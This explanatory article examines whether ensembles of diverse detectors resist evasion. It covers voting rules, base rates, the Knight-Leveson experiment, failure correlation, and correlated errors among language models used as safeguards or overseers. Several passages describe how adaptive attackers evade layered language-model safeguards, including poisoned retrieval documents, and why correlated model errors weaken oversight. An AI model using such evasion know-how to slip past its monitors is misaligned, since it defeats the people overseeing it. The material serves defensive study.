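# Defending with several diverse detectors instead of one model: whether diversity makes evasion harder

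## Detectors, evasion and the combining of verdicts

A detector is a program or model that scores an input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Antivirus products run detectors on files, intrusion detection systems run them on network traffic and system logs, and companies that offer language models run them on users' prompts and the models' answers. An operator can run several detectors on the same input and merge their verdicts into one decision. The detectors then form an ensemble, each detector is a member, and the rule or program that merges the verdicts is the combiner.

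The arrangement has a longer history in reliable software engineering. In 1977 Avižienis introduced N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a consensus process settles the output. *Using design diversity and optimal adjudication for detecting malicious web scraping* (Magalhães Marques, 2022) lists railway signalling, Airbus flight controls and the protection of the Darlington nuclear reactor among its uses. In security, the advice to combine detectors that look for known attack patterns with detectors that look for unusual behaviour dates to 1988, according to *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000).

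In security, unlike in reliability, an attacker is searching for inputs that evade detection. Whether using several detectors makes that search harder depends on their diversity, meaning the degree to which they fail on different inputs. Two detectors from different makers that share no code still have little diversity if the same attacks evade both.

### From score to verdict

A detector gives each input x a score s(x) and raises an alarm when s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is its threshold. Its miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering τ reduces misses but adds false alarms, so both error rates depend on the chosen threshold.

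Operators usually set the threshold τ by running the detector on normal data and choosing the value at which a given share, say 5%, would set off the alarm. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) describes this procedure for detectors of inputs unlike a model's training data. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did the same with safeguards around a language model, setting the thresholds to block 1% of a collection of 805 ordinary instructions. They also found that these thresholds did not keep the false-alarm rate at 1% on other collections of harmless text, so the rate depends on the inputs as well as the detector. The miss rate is even less reliable, because it depends on the attacks in the test, and real attackers choose their own.

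*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that published papers compute "false alarm rate" by several incompatible formulas, some of which count missed attacks.

### Evasion and what the attacker knows

Evasion means altering a harmful input so that a detector classifies it as harmless but it keeps its harmful effect. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) gives the example of malware whose code an attacker modifies until a classifier labels it legitimate. For images, researchers formally define the problem as finding a change δ to an input x such that the model errs on x + δ and the size of δ stays under a bound. For malware or prompts, the size of the change matters less than whether the input remains harmful, so a change that stops a malicious program from running does not count as evasion.

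The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) places evasion at the deployment stage and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker controls training data, model parameters or the learning algorithm's code. Poisoning one detector in an ensemble may let the attacker influence that detector's verdicts on many inputs at once.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). A black-box attacker knows very little about the system and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. A gray-box attacker is somewhere in between and might, for instance, know a model's architecture but not its parameters.

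An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. NIST classifies adaptive attacks as white-box, but an attack can be adaptive without being white-box. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its adaptive attacker the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its weights or gradients. This usage fits detection better, because an attacker may well know which detection products a company runs without being able to inspect their internals.

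*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters whether the attacker adapts. It tested three successive checks to protect language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, where the attack consists of planting false documents. The checks cut the success rate of a ready-made attack from 79% to 1%. An adaptive attacker succeeded 62% of the time against the same checks, compared with 56% when there was no defence. The 1% figure correctly measures resistance to one fixed attack, but it is almost no evidence of how hard the checks are to evade.

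### Two claims for several detectors

The joint-evasion claim is that an attacker facing several detectors must get past all of them with the same input. Mohanty and colleagues reason that a single checkpoint gives an adaptive attacker only one thing to study, whereas three checks on different signals must all fail on one document. An attacker with three files that each get past a different detector may still have no file that gets past all three, because a change that lowers one detector's score may leave another's unchanged or raise it. However, their own adaptive result shows that building the checks differently does not guarantee this effect.

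The disagreement claim is that if an attacker has fooled or corrupted one detector, the others will return a different verdict, which reveals the attack. A set of slides, *Diversity Based Detection of Security Anomalies*, describes the general method, which is to give the same input to components that do the same job but differ in some way, then compare their outputs. Nobody has to describe the attack in advance, and according to the slides' abstract, the method can under the best circumstances detect even zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that defenders do not yet know about. The method works only if the attack leaves at least one component unaffected and harmless inputs rarely make the components disagree. A canary detector is a second detector that an operator keeps to reveal attacks in this way.

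How much the disagreement claim adds depends on the rule for combining verdicts. If one alarm is enough to block an input, an attack that fools two of three detectors is still blocked, and the split verdict only helps to identify which detectors failed. If blocking takes a majority, the same attack gets through, and the third detector's alarm is the only sign of it.

### The case for one strong model

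One argument for putting the whole effort into a single detector instead is that one model can weigh all the evidence together. Suppose that compressing its own code is ten times as common among malicious programs as among harmless ones, that rewriting many files at once is also ten times as common, and that the two traits occur independently within each group. The combination of both traits is then a hundred times as common among malicious programs. A model that uses both traits and raises the alarm at a ratio of fifty will flag a program that has them. Two detectors with the same threshold that each use only one trait will see a ratio of ten and raise no alarm, and no rule for combining those two verdicts can recover the attack.

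*TAD* (2022), a study of evasion against network intrusion detection, describes a weakness in majority voting. Some attacks alter only a few features of the traffic, so only the few detectors that receive those features can notice, and the rest outvote them. *TAD* used the Dempster-Shafer rule to merge the detectors' degrees of belief instead of counting votes, and the merged result detected more than the individual detectors did. So part of the loss comes from splitting the input among detectors, and part from reducing scores to yes or no. Giving every detector the whole input avoids the first problem, and combining scores reduces the second.

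The other argument for a single model is practical, since there is only one system to harden and patch. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, write that each further intrusion detector brings more false alarms, a higher cost of ownership and more computation at run time. Magalhães Marques cites an analysis of a real system, developed in two variants over seven years, in which the second variant added between 42% and 71% of the cost of a single one. With off-the-shelf products, the added cost is limited to licences, set-up and maintenance. The combiner can also fail, and Boiten (2015), in *Diversity and Adjudication*, warns that this risk may defeat the purpose of having several versions if the combiner is complex.

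Littlewood and Strigini argue that how much redundancy adds to an attacker's work depends on the threat. The work grows N-fold if the attacker must guess a separate, well-chosen password for each of N servers, but it barely grows if all the servers have the same flaw. This is their reply to sceptics of redundancy, who say that whoever can defeat one defence can defeat two copies of it. Among detectors, that objection holds for copies and for any others that share the weakness the attacker has found.

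### Rules for combining verdicts

Let uᵢ be 1 if member i raises an alarm and 0 if it stays silent. A single formula, which *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) gives for networks of sensors, covers the common voting rules: the ensemble raises an alarm when

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ ≥ k.

With k = 1 this is the any-alarm rule, under which one flag is enough to block the input. With k = n it is the all-must-alarm rule. The majority rule sets k to the smallest whole number above n/2. Ties can occur only when n is even. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* counts a tie as an alarm, while a rule that requires more than half of the detectors to flag the input lets it pass. A weighted rule multiplies each uᵢ by a weight before adding, so that some detectors count more than others.

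Whatever the members are like, the any-alarm rule catches every attack that at least one member catches, so its miss rate is at most the lowest among the members. It also repeats every member's false alarms, so its false-alarm rate is at least the highest among the members. Under the all-must-alarm rule, the false-alarm rate is at most the lowest among the members, and the miss rate is at least the highest.

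A learned rule takes account of which members raised the alarm as well as how many. Magalhães Marques describes one under the name "optimal adjudication". The operator collects past inputs whose true nature is known, sorts them by the pattern of verdicts they produced, and counts the attacks and the harmless inputs behind each pattern. From then on the combiner raises an alarm on the patterns where attacks were in the majority. The thesis illustrates this with invented counts for three members:

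| Members that raised an alarm | Attacks | Harmless inputs | Learned decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13 | 78 | pass |
| 1 only | 54 | 5 | alarm |
| 2 only | 43 | 45 | pass |
| 3 only | 31 | 10 | alarm |
| 1 and 2 | 23 | 9 | alarm |
| 1 and 3 | 12 | 17 | pass |
| 2 and 3 | 8 | 2 | alarm |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 156 | 37 | alarm |

The learned rule raises an alarm when member 1 or member 3 alone does, but passes the input when those two raise alarms together. A rule that only counts alarms could not do that. Over these 543 inputs, the learned rule makes 131 errors, any-alarm 138, majority 206 and all-must-alarm 221. The learned rule cannot do worse than the others here, because it was learned from these same inputs. It can also weight misses and false alarms differently, by raising an alarm whenever the number of attacks behind a pattern, times the weight of a miss, exceeds the number of harmless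 inputs behind it, times the weight of a false alarm.

Combining verdicts by pattern requires many labelled past cases. The number of patterns doubles with every member, from 8 for three members to 1,024 for ten, and a pattern seen in only a few past cases gives a poor estimate. New attacks can also change what a pattern means. If an attacker learns to evade members 1 and 3, the cases that only member 2 flags will include more attacks than before, and the combiner will keep letting them pass.

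### The arithmetic for independent members

Suppose that member i has miss rate mᵢ and false-alarm rate fᵢ, and that the members err independently. That is, a member's chance of missing a harmful input does not depend on whether the others miss it, and its chance of flagging a harmless input does not depend on whether the others flag it. The ensemble's miss and false-alarm rates can then be calculated by multiplying probabilities.

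- Any-alarm: miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ, and false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ).
- All-must-alarm: miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)…(1 − mₙ), and false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ.

An any-alarm ensemble misses only if every member misses, which gives the product. It avoids a false alarm only if every member raises no alarm, which gives the other expression. For the majority rule, one adds the probabilities of every combination in which enough members err.

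If three independent detectors each miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless inputs, the any-alarm rule has a miss rate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, and a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. The ensemble lets through a hundredth of the attacks that one detector would, but flags almost three times as many harmless inputs. The majority rule misses an attack when exactly two detectors miss it (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027) or all three do (0.001), for a total miss rate of 2.8%. The same calculation with 1% in place of 10% gives a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, so the majority rule both misses fewer attacks and raises fewer false alarms than a single detector. The all-must-alarm rule misses 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, of attacks and flags 0.0001% of harmless inputs, or one in a million.

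The comparison somewhat overstates or understates each rule's performance because it keeps the thresholds fixed. An operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms in total would have to tighten each member of the any-alarm ensemble to about 0.33%, and each would then miss more than 10% of attacks. The ensemble would still miss fewer attacks than the single detector as long as each member's miss rate stayed below 46%, the cube root of 10%. Under the majority rule, the operator could instead loosen each member to about 5.9% false alarms and catch more attacks with the same total false-alarm rate.

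Adding detectors to a majority vote helps only if each detector is accurate enough. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) finds that, when malware detectors err independently, majority voting is almost perfect with twenty or more detectors that each miss under 20% of malware. At a miss rate of 30%, it takes about fifty detectors, and at 50% or above, majority voting is useless however many take part. This limit matters because an evader tries to raise the detectors' miss rates on the inputs it wants to get past them. If an attacker gets each of three independent detectors to miss 60% of the time, the majority rule misses 64.8%, which is worse than one detector alone, while the any-alarm rule misses 21.6%.

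### When attacks are rare

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds small, and 2.97% not much worse. What an operator experiences, though, is the share of alarms that turn out to be real, and this depends on how common attacks are. If p is the proportion of inputs that are attacks, M the miss rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p(1 − M) / [p(1 − M) + (1 − p)F].

Axelsson introduced the point to intrusion detection with a medical example. A test is right 99% of the time, both for the sick and for the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has a chance of about 1% of being ill, because the few errors among a very large number of healthy people swamp the correct results among the sick. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy. With one attack in 10,000 inputs, the three detectors fare as follows on a million inputs, 100 of which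 are attacks:

| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Any-alarm | 99.9 | 29,698 | 0.3% |
| Majority | 97.2 | 298 | 25% |
| All-must-alarm | 72.9 | 1 | 99% |

The any-alarm rule catches about ten more attacks than a single detector but also raises some 19,700 more false alarms. Catching more attacks would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. If the single detector caught every attack, that share would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%, whereas cutting its false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about 8%. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small computer installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion touching ten records. Even if every intrusion were detected, only 66% of alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, and about 2% at a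 rate of one in 1,000.

People stop responding to alarms when too many are false. Axelsson had no experiments on intrusion detection to draw on, but he concluded from studies of power stations, paper mills and other plants that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. Even the majority rule exceeds that level, with three false alarms for every real one. Erbacher calculated that a network taking in 2.5 terabytes a day, with false alarms on 0.37% of packets and analysts who each clear twelve alerts an hour, would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. Treating each packet as a separate decision makes the problem look as bad as possible, and Erbacher grants that analysing whole sessions is less troublesome. On the other hand, the traffic figure dates from 2011.

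Test results often hide this because attacks make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. Erbacher mentions a test set in which 40% of the data are attacks. On such a set, about 98% of the single detector's alarms would be real, compared with 0.9% at a rate of one attack in 10,000. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting both precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks caught). It adds that these figures are also misleading when attacks are overrepresented in the test set.

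Learned rules have the same problem because of their training data. The thesis's counts include 340 attacks and only 203 harmless inputs. The strongest sign of an attack, an alarm from member 1 alone, is about 6.4 times as common among the attacks as among the harmless inputs. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, an input with that pattern would still be about 1,550 times as likely to be harmless as to be an attack. A combiner that treated a miss and a false alarm as equally bad would then never raise an alarm, so whoever sets one up has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each attack caught.

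The any-alarm rule therefore suits cases where a false alarm is easy to handle, for instance where it triggers a further automatic check, and the majority rule suits cases where a person must look at every alarm. This advice relies on the error rates worked out here for ensembles and the shares of real alarms calculated from them, all of which assume that the detectors err independently. Two software versions that each fail once in a thousand uses would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent, but Littlewood and Strigini call claims of such independence "rarely (if ever) correct". If the three detectors missed exactly the same attacks, the any-alarm miss rate would be 10% instead of 0.1%.

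## How often detectors fail on the same input

N-version programming, which runs separately written versions of one program, also relied on independence. Avizienis's "fundamental conjecture" was that programmers who work separately will seldom make design faults that cause similar errors at the same moment. Some proponents concluded that each version could be tested less, because a majority vote would mask its faults. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. High cost kept the approach mostly within safety-critical engineering, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply.

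### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the conjecture statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at one university in Virginia and another in California wrote 27 programs from a single specification of a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether they come from a threat, so the task resembles a detector's. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

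Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. The test statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, although independence implies less than one such case in a million. Two inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

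Programs written far apart also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on 936, including all of those 323. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would most likely have had none in common.

Using several programs still helped a great deal. The published counts can be averaged over every possible pair and trio of the 27 programs:

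| Event | Times per million inputs | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 702 | 702 |
| Both of two programs fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| At least two of three programs fail | 37 | 1.1 |

The second row corresponds to a miss under the any-alarm rule with two members, and the third to a miss under the majority rule with three. A majority vote cut failures to about a nineteenth of a single program's, but there were still about 34 times as many as independence would predict.

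Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not true at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of 0 or of 180 degrees between them. Some faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code, but they made programs fail together because of what the programs had to compute for that input.

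### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the programmers were students on a course, the problem was small and the testing was inadequate. They also pointed to their own study at UCLA, in which teams wrote six programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because a voter compares outputs and different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. They found no evidence in the published papers that the UCLA group had tested whether failures were independent. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, so it gave programmers less room to differ than a six-page specification that stated only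 what the program must do.

This reply comes from one side of the argument, but a second set of programs supports it. A NASA-led project had 20 programs written at four universities and ran them on 921,000 inputs, and their failures were not independent either. Knight and one of the critics, Kelly, both co-wrote the published account, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). Strigini (2007) reviewed the experiments of that period in *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components* and wrote that diversity had improved reliability every time, but that separate development did not make failures independent.

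One of the criticisms does not carry over to detectors. Joseph, another of the former students, argued that a vote goes wrong only if the failed programs give similar wrong outputs, because the voter would detect differing ones. But a detector that fails on a harmful input can be wrong in only one way, by letting it pass. Two detectors that miss the same attack therefore always agree, and a combiner that receives only their verdicts cannot detect the failure.

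### Why separate work does not give separate failures

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained the pattern with a model in which some inputs are harder than others. Their model concerns programs, but it works the same way for detectors.

Let θ(x) be the share of all the detectors that a team might build for a task that would miss the harmful input x. Harmful inputs arrive with probabilities P(x), so the average miss rate is

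p = Σ P(x) θ(x).

Now let two teams build a detector each without any contact. For a given input x, the teams' results are independent, and both detectors miss it with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs, the joint failure rate is

Σ P(x) θ(x)² = p² + Var(θ),

because the average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. The variance is never negative, so joint failure is at least p². It equals p² only if every input is equally difficult.

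Suppose two detectors catch everything in the easier half of the harmful inputs, and each misses inputs in the harder half 20% of the time, independently of the other. Each detector's average miss rate is 10%, so if their misses were independent over all harmful inputs, both would miss the same input 1% of the time. The actual rate is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, or 2%. The extra percentage point equals the variance of the miss rate across inputs. An input that the first detector misses must come from the harder half, so the second detector's chance of missing it is 20% instead of 10%.

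The relative discrepancy grows with each additional detector. With three detectors, 0.4% of inputs get past all of them, which is four times the 0.1% expected if they failed independently. With five, 0.016% of inputs get past all of them, which is sixteen times the expected 0.001%.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, points out that engineers had used "independent" in several senses. Even if teams work independently and their programs fail independently on any given input, the programs will still tend to fail together on an unknown input, because one program's failure is evidence that the input is difficult. His example is an aircraft with computerised flight controls, for which landing in severe wind shear is harder to program than level flight in good weather. For malware detectors, a difficult input might be a file whose harmful part is encrypted,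 which is a problem for every team even if they work separately.

### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to versions that teams build by different methods. What is difficult for one method may then be easy for another. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the chances that detectors built by methods A and B miss input x, joint failure is

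Σ P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods have trouble with the same inputs, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. With a single method, the covariance becomes the variance, which gives the Eckhardt-Lee result again.

Negative covariance makes joint failure rarer than it would be under independence. Suppose that method A misses 15% of one half of the inputs and 5% of the other half, and that method B does the reverse. Both miss 10% on average, so independent failures would coincide on 1% of inputs. If their misses are independent only within each half, they coincide on 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.75%. If A instead missed 20% of the first half and none of the second, and B did the reverse, they would never miss the same input.

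Even without negative covariance, mixing methods has an advantage. The average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, and multiplying out the square shows that

joint failure of A with B ≤ ½ (joint failure of two A detectors + joint failure of two B detectors).

When pairs built by either method alone do equally well, a mixed pair does at least as well, but this does not hold when one method is much better than the other. Suppose a detector built by method A has a 2% chance of missing any given input, and one built by method B has a 20% chance. The detectors in an A pair both miss 0.04% of inputs, while those in a mixed pair both miss 0.4%, ten times as many.

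The theorem does not show which methods to choose. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, distinguish the decisions a project team can make to promote diversity, such as requiring different programming languages, from the resulting diversity of failures. The team controls the decisions, but their effects are hard to predict. In a later review, Strigini adds that neither mathematics nor experiments gave good grounds for assuming that more varied faults lead to more varied failures.

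*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Detectors could also become less diverse if their makers all retrain them on the same collection of missed attacks. Each detector would improve, but the retraining would leave out the same attacks for all of them.

### Failure correlation

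The difficulty functions θ are unknown in practice, but the joint failure of two particular detectors is easy to measure on a set of attacks. Write 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. If the miss rates are p₁ and p₂, the variance of each detector's results is p(1 − p), and the covariance between them is the joint failure rate minus p₁p₂. The failure correlation r is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, which gives

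joint failure = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

This is an identity, so it holds for any two detectors on any set of attacks. With two miss rates of 10%, it reduces to 0.01 + 0.09r:

| Failure correlation r | Joint failure |
|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% |
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both will miss the same attack 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their misses nearly quadruples that rate to 3.7%, and complete overlap raises it to 10%. Negative correlation can lower it by at most one percentage point, so it helps little when the detectors are already good.

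When the miss rates differ, the failure correlation r cannot reach 1, and a moderate value may mean that one detector adds nothing to the other. The Virginia program with 323 failures and the California program that repeated all of them have an r of about 0.59. Both fail on all 323 of those inputs, so adding the California program to the Virginia program does not reduce the misses. Comparing the joint failure rate with the better detector's own miss rate is therefore safer than judging r by itself.

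### Comparing two detectors with one at equal false alarms

Under the any-alarm rule, adding a second detector also adds its false alarms. The operator could instead lower the first detector's threshold, which also raises the false-alarm rate, so a fair comparison sets both options to the same rate.

Suppose that a detector misses 10% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs. Adding a second detector with the same error rates, whose false alarms are independent of the first's, raises the total false-alarm rate to 1.99%. Suppose also that lowering the first detector's threshold until it alone flags 1.99% would cut its misses to 7%. The second detector is worth adding only if the pair misses less than 7%:

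0.01 + 0.09r < 0.07, so r < 0.67.

At a correlation of 0.3, the pair misses 3.7% and is clearly the better choice. At 0.8, it misses 8.2%, and lowering the first detector's threshold is better. The correlation at which the choice changes depends heavily on how much a lower threshold reduces the first detector's misses. If they fell to 3%, adding the second detector would be better only at correlations below about 0.22.

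Adding a second detector compares better with lowering the first detector's threshold when the two detectors' false alarms overlap. If half of the second detector's false alarms fall on inputs that the first already flags, it adds only half a percentage point to the total false-alarm rate. To match that total, the first detector alone can lower its threshold only enough to add the same half point. The best partner under the any-alarm rule therefore misses different attacks but raises false alarms on the same harmless inputs. An operator has to measure both kinds of overlap, because how often the detectors miss the same attacks can't be used to infer how often they flag the same harmless inputs.

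### From accidents to attackers

In 2004 Littlewood and Strigini applied the models to security, using intrusion detectors as their main example. They defended the use of probability against critics who said that attacks are deliberate and so not random, arguing that the defender still does not know which attack will come next. The probability P(x) describes this uncertainty, where x is the attack together with its circumstances, such as network load. The probability that two intrusion detectors both fail then follows the Littlewood-Miller formula.

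It follows that the two best detectors do not necessarily make the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini recommended measuring miss rates by type of attack, because a single average hides which detectors complement each other. In this invented example, three detectors each miss 10% of attacks overall:

| Attack type | Share of attacks | A misses | B misses | C misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 80% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
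| Type 2 | 20% | 42% | 42% | 2% |
| All attacks | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If misses are independent within each attack type, the share of attacks that both A and B miss is 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 3.56%. For A and C, it is 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.42 × 0.02 = 0.36%, about a tenth as much. Independence within a type is a weaker assumption than independence overall, and the operator can bound these shares without it. The share of a type that both detectors miss cannot exceed the share that the better one misses alone, so at most 2% of all attacks get past both A and C, however their failures overlap. The same bound for A and B is 10%.

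Littlewood and Strigini expected designers to have a better chance of choosing complementary intrusion detectors than complementary software versions. Much of what an intrusion detector misses follows from the cues it uses, which a designer can know in advance, whereas nobody knows where the bugs in a program are. They gave no measurements of real pairs of detectors. Published tests at the time mostly reported average detection rates, and the most detailed one they cited used eight broad categories of attack.

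The main difficulty is that attackers choose the shares in the second column. If they send only type 2 attacks, joint failure rises from 3.56% to 17.6% for A and B, but only to 0.84% for A and C. The complementary pair is therefore also less sensitive to a change in the mix.

But suppose one attack in a thousand is of a third type, which both A and C always miss. On a test with the original mix, their joint failure rate would rise only from 0.36% to about 0.46%. An attacker who finds the third type can use it every time, which raises the joint failure rate to 100%. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders who discover a security hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it.

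Failure correlation can reveal only so much about evasion because a joint failure rate, like a single detector's miss rate, depends on the attacks in the test. Against an adaptive attacker, the outcome may depend on whether any input within reach is likely to be missed by both detectors, and on how much searching it takes to find one. Random testing cannot easily rule out such an input. If two detectors have no joint misses on 1,000 randomly chosen attacks, their true joint failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level.

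### Measures of diversity

Failure correlation is one of many statistics for how differently two detectors fail. Most of them use the same four quantities, namely the shares of attacks that both detectors catch (a), only the first misses (b), only the second misses (c) and both miss (d). For two detectors with 10% miss rates and a correlation of 0.3, these are 83.7%, 6.3%, 6.3% and 3.7%. Some common measures for this pair are:

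- Double fault, which is d, the joint failure rate itself: 3.7%.
- Disagreement, b + c: 12.6%.
- The Q statistic, (ad − bc) / (ad + bc), which is 0 under independence: 0.77.
- Error consistency, the agreement beyond what the two miss rates would produce by chance, as a share of the most that is possible: 0.30.

The same pair scores 0.77 on one statistic and 0.30 on another, so a diversity figure means little unless its author says which statistic it is.

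Kuncheva and Whitaker compared such measures for ensembles of classifiers and found that they predict the ensemble's accuracy only imperfectly. This is partly because diverse members are not necessarily good ones, since weak detectors disagree often simply because they make so many mistakes. For example, two independent detectors that each miss 20% of attacks disagree on 32% of them and have a correlation of 0. They are more diverse than the pair above on both measures, but they jointly miss 4% of attacks rather than 3.7%.

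With three or more members, measures that look only at pairs also leave out something important. Take three detectors that each miss 10% of attacks, and let every pair of them miss exactly 1% together, so that all the pairwise correlations are 0. The share that all three miss can still vary:

| All three miss | Any-alarm miss rate | Majority miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1% (full independence) | 0.1% | 2.8% |
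| 1% | 1% | 1.0% |

The pattern of joint misses that is best for the any-alarm rule is worst for the majority rule. If different pairs of detectors miss different attacks, some detector always raises the alarm, but the majority rule misses the many attacks that two of the three detectors miss. If all the pairs miss the same attacks, the majority rule misses only those, but the any-alarm rule misses them too. No pairwise statistic can distinguish these cases, and no single diversity score can rank ensembles correctly for both rules. An operator with the data to compute a diversity score can usually calculate the ensemble's miss rate directly.

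### Correlated errors between language models

Some detectors are now language models or are built from them, which raises the question of whether models from different companies make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Stanford's Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

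| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on Helm, gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict when both were wrong. Some of this agreement comes from shared origins. Two Meta models, one of which is the other with vision added, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

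They also used regression to find which pairs agree most. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with another 7.6 points. On Helm, where the architecture was often secret, sharing a developer accounted for only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement on errors was about 13.5 points higher, at roughly 74%. Choosing models from different companies therefore removed only a small part of the overlap, and choosing the most accurate ones added to it.

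For a third data set, which had no multiple-choice answers, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. They also rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves for comparison. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from the human ratings was about 0.65. Having the same developer made no statistically clear difference. These ratings are closer to a detector's score than exam answers are, but they are subjective, so part of the correlation may reflect a way in which all the models differ from the human raters.

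Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which they call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It extends error consistency in two ways, by treating different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probabilities that a model assigns to the answers instead of only its first choice. The calculation has three steps:

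1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each answer and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs.
2. Calculate the agreement c_exp that two independent models would reach if they assigned the same average probability to correct answers and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones.
3. CAPA is (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers. Independent models would agree on 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 52% of questions. If these two agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. CAPA is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and negative when they agree less often.

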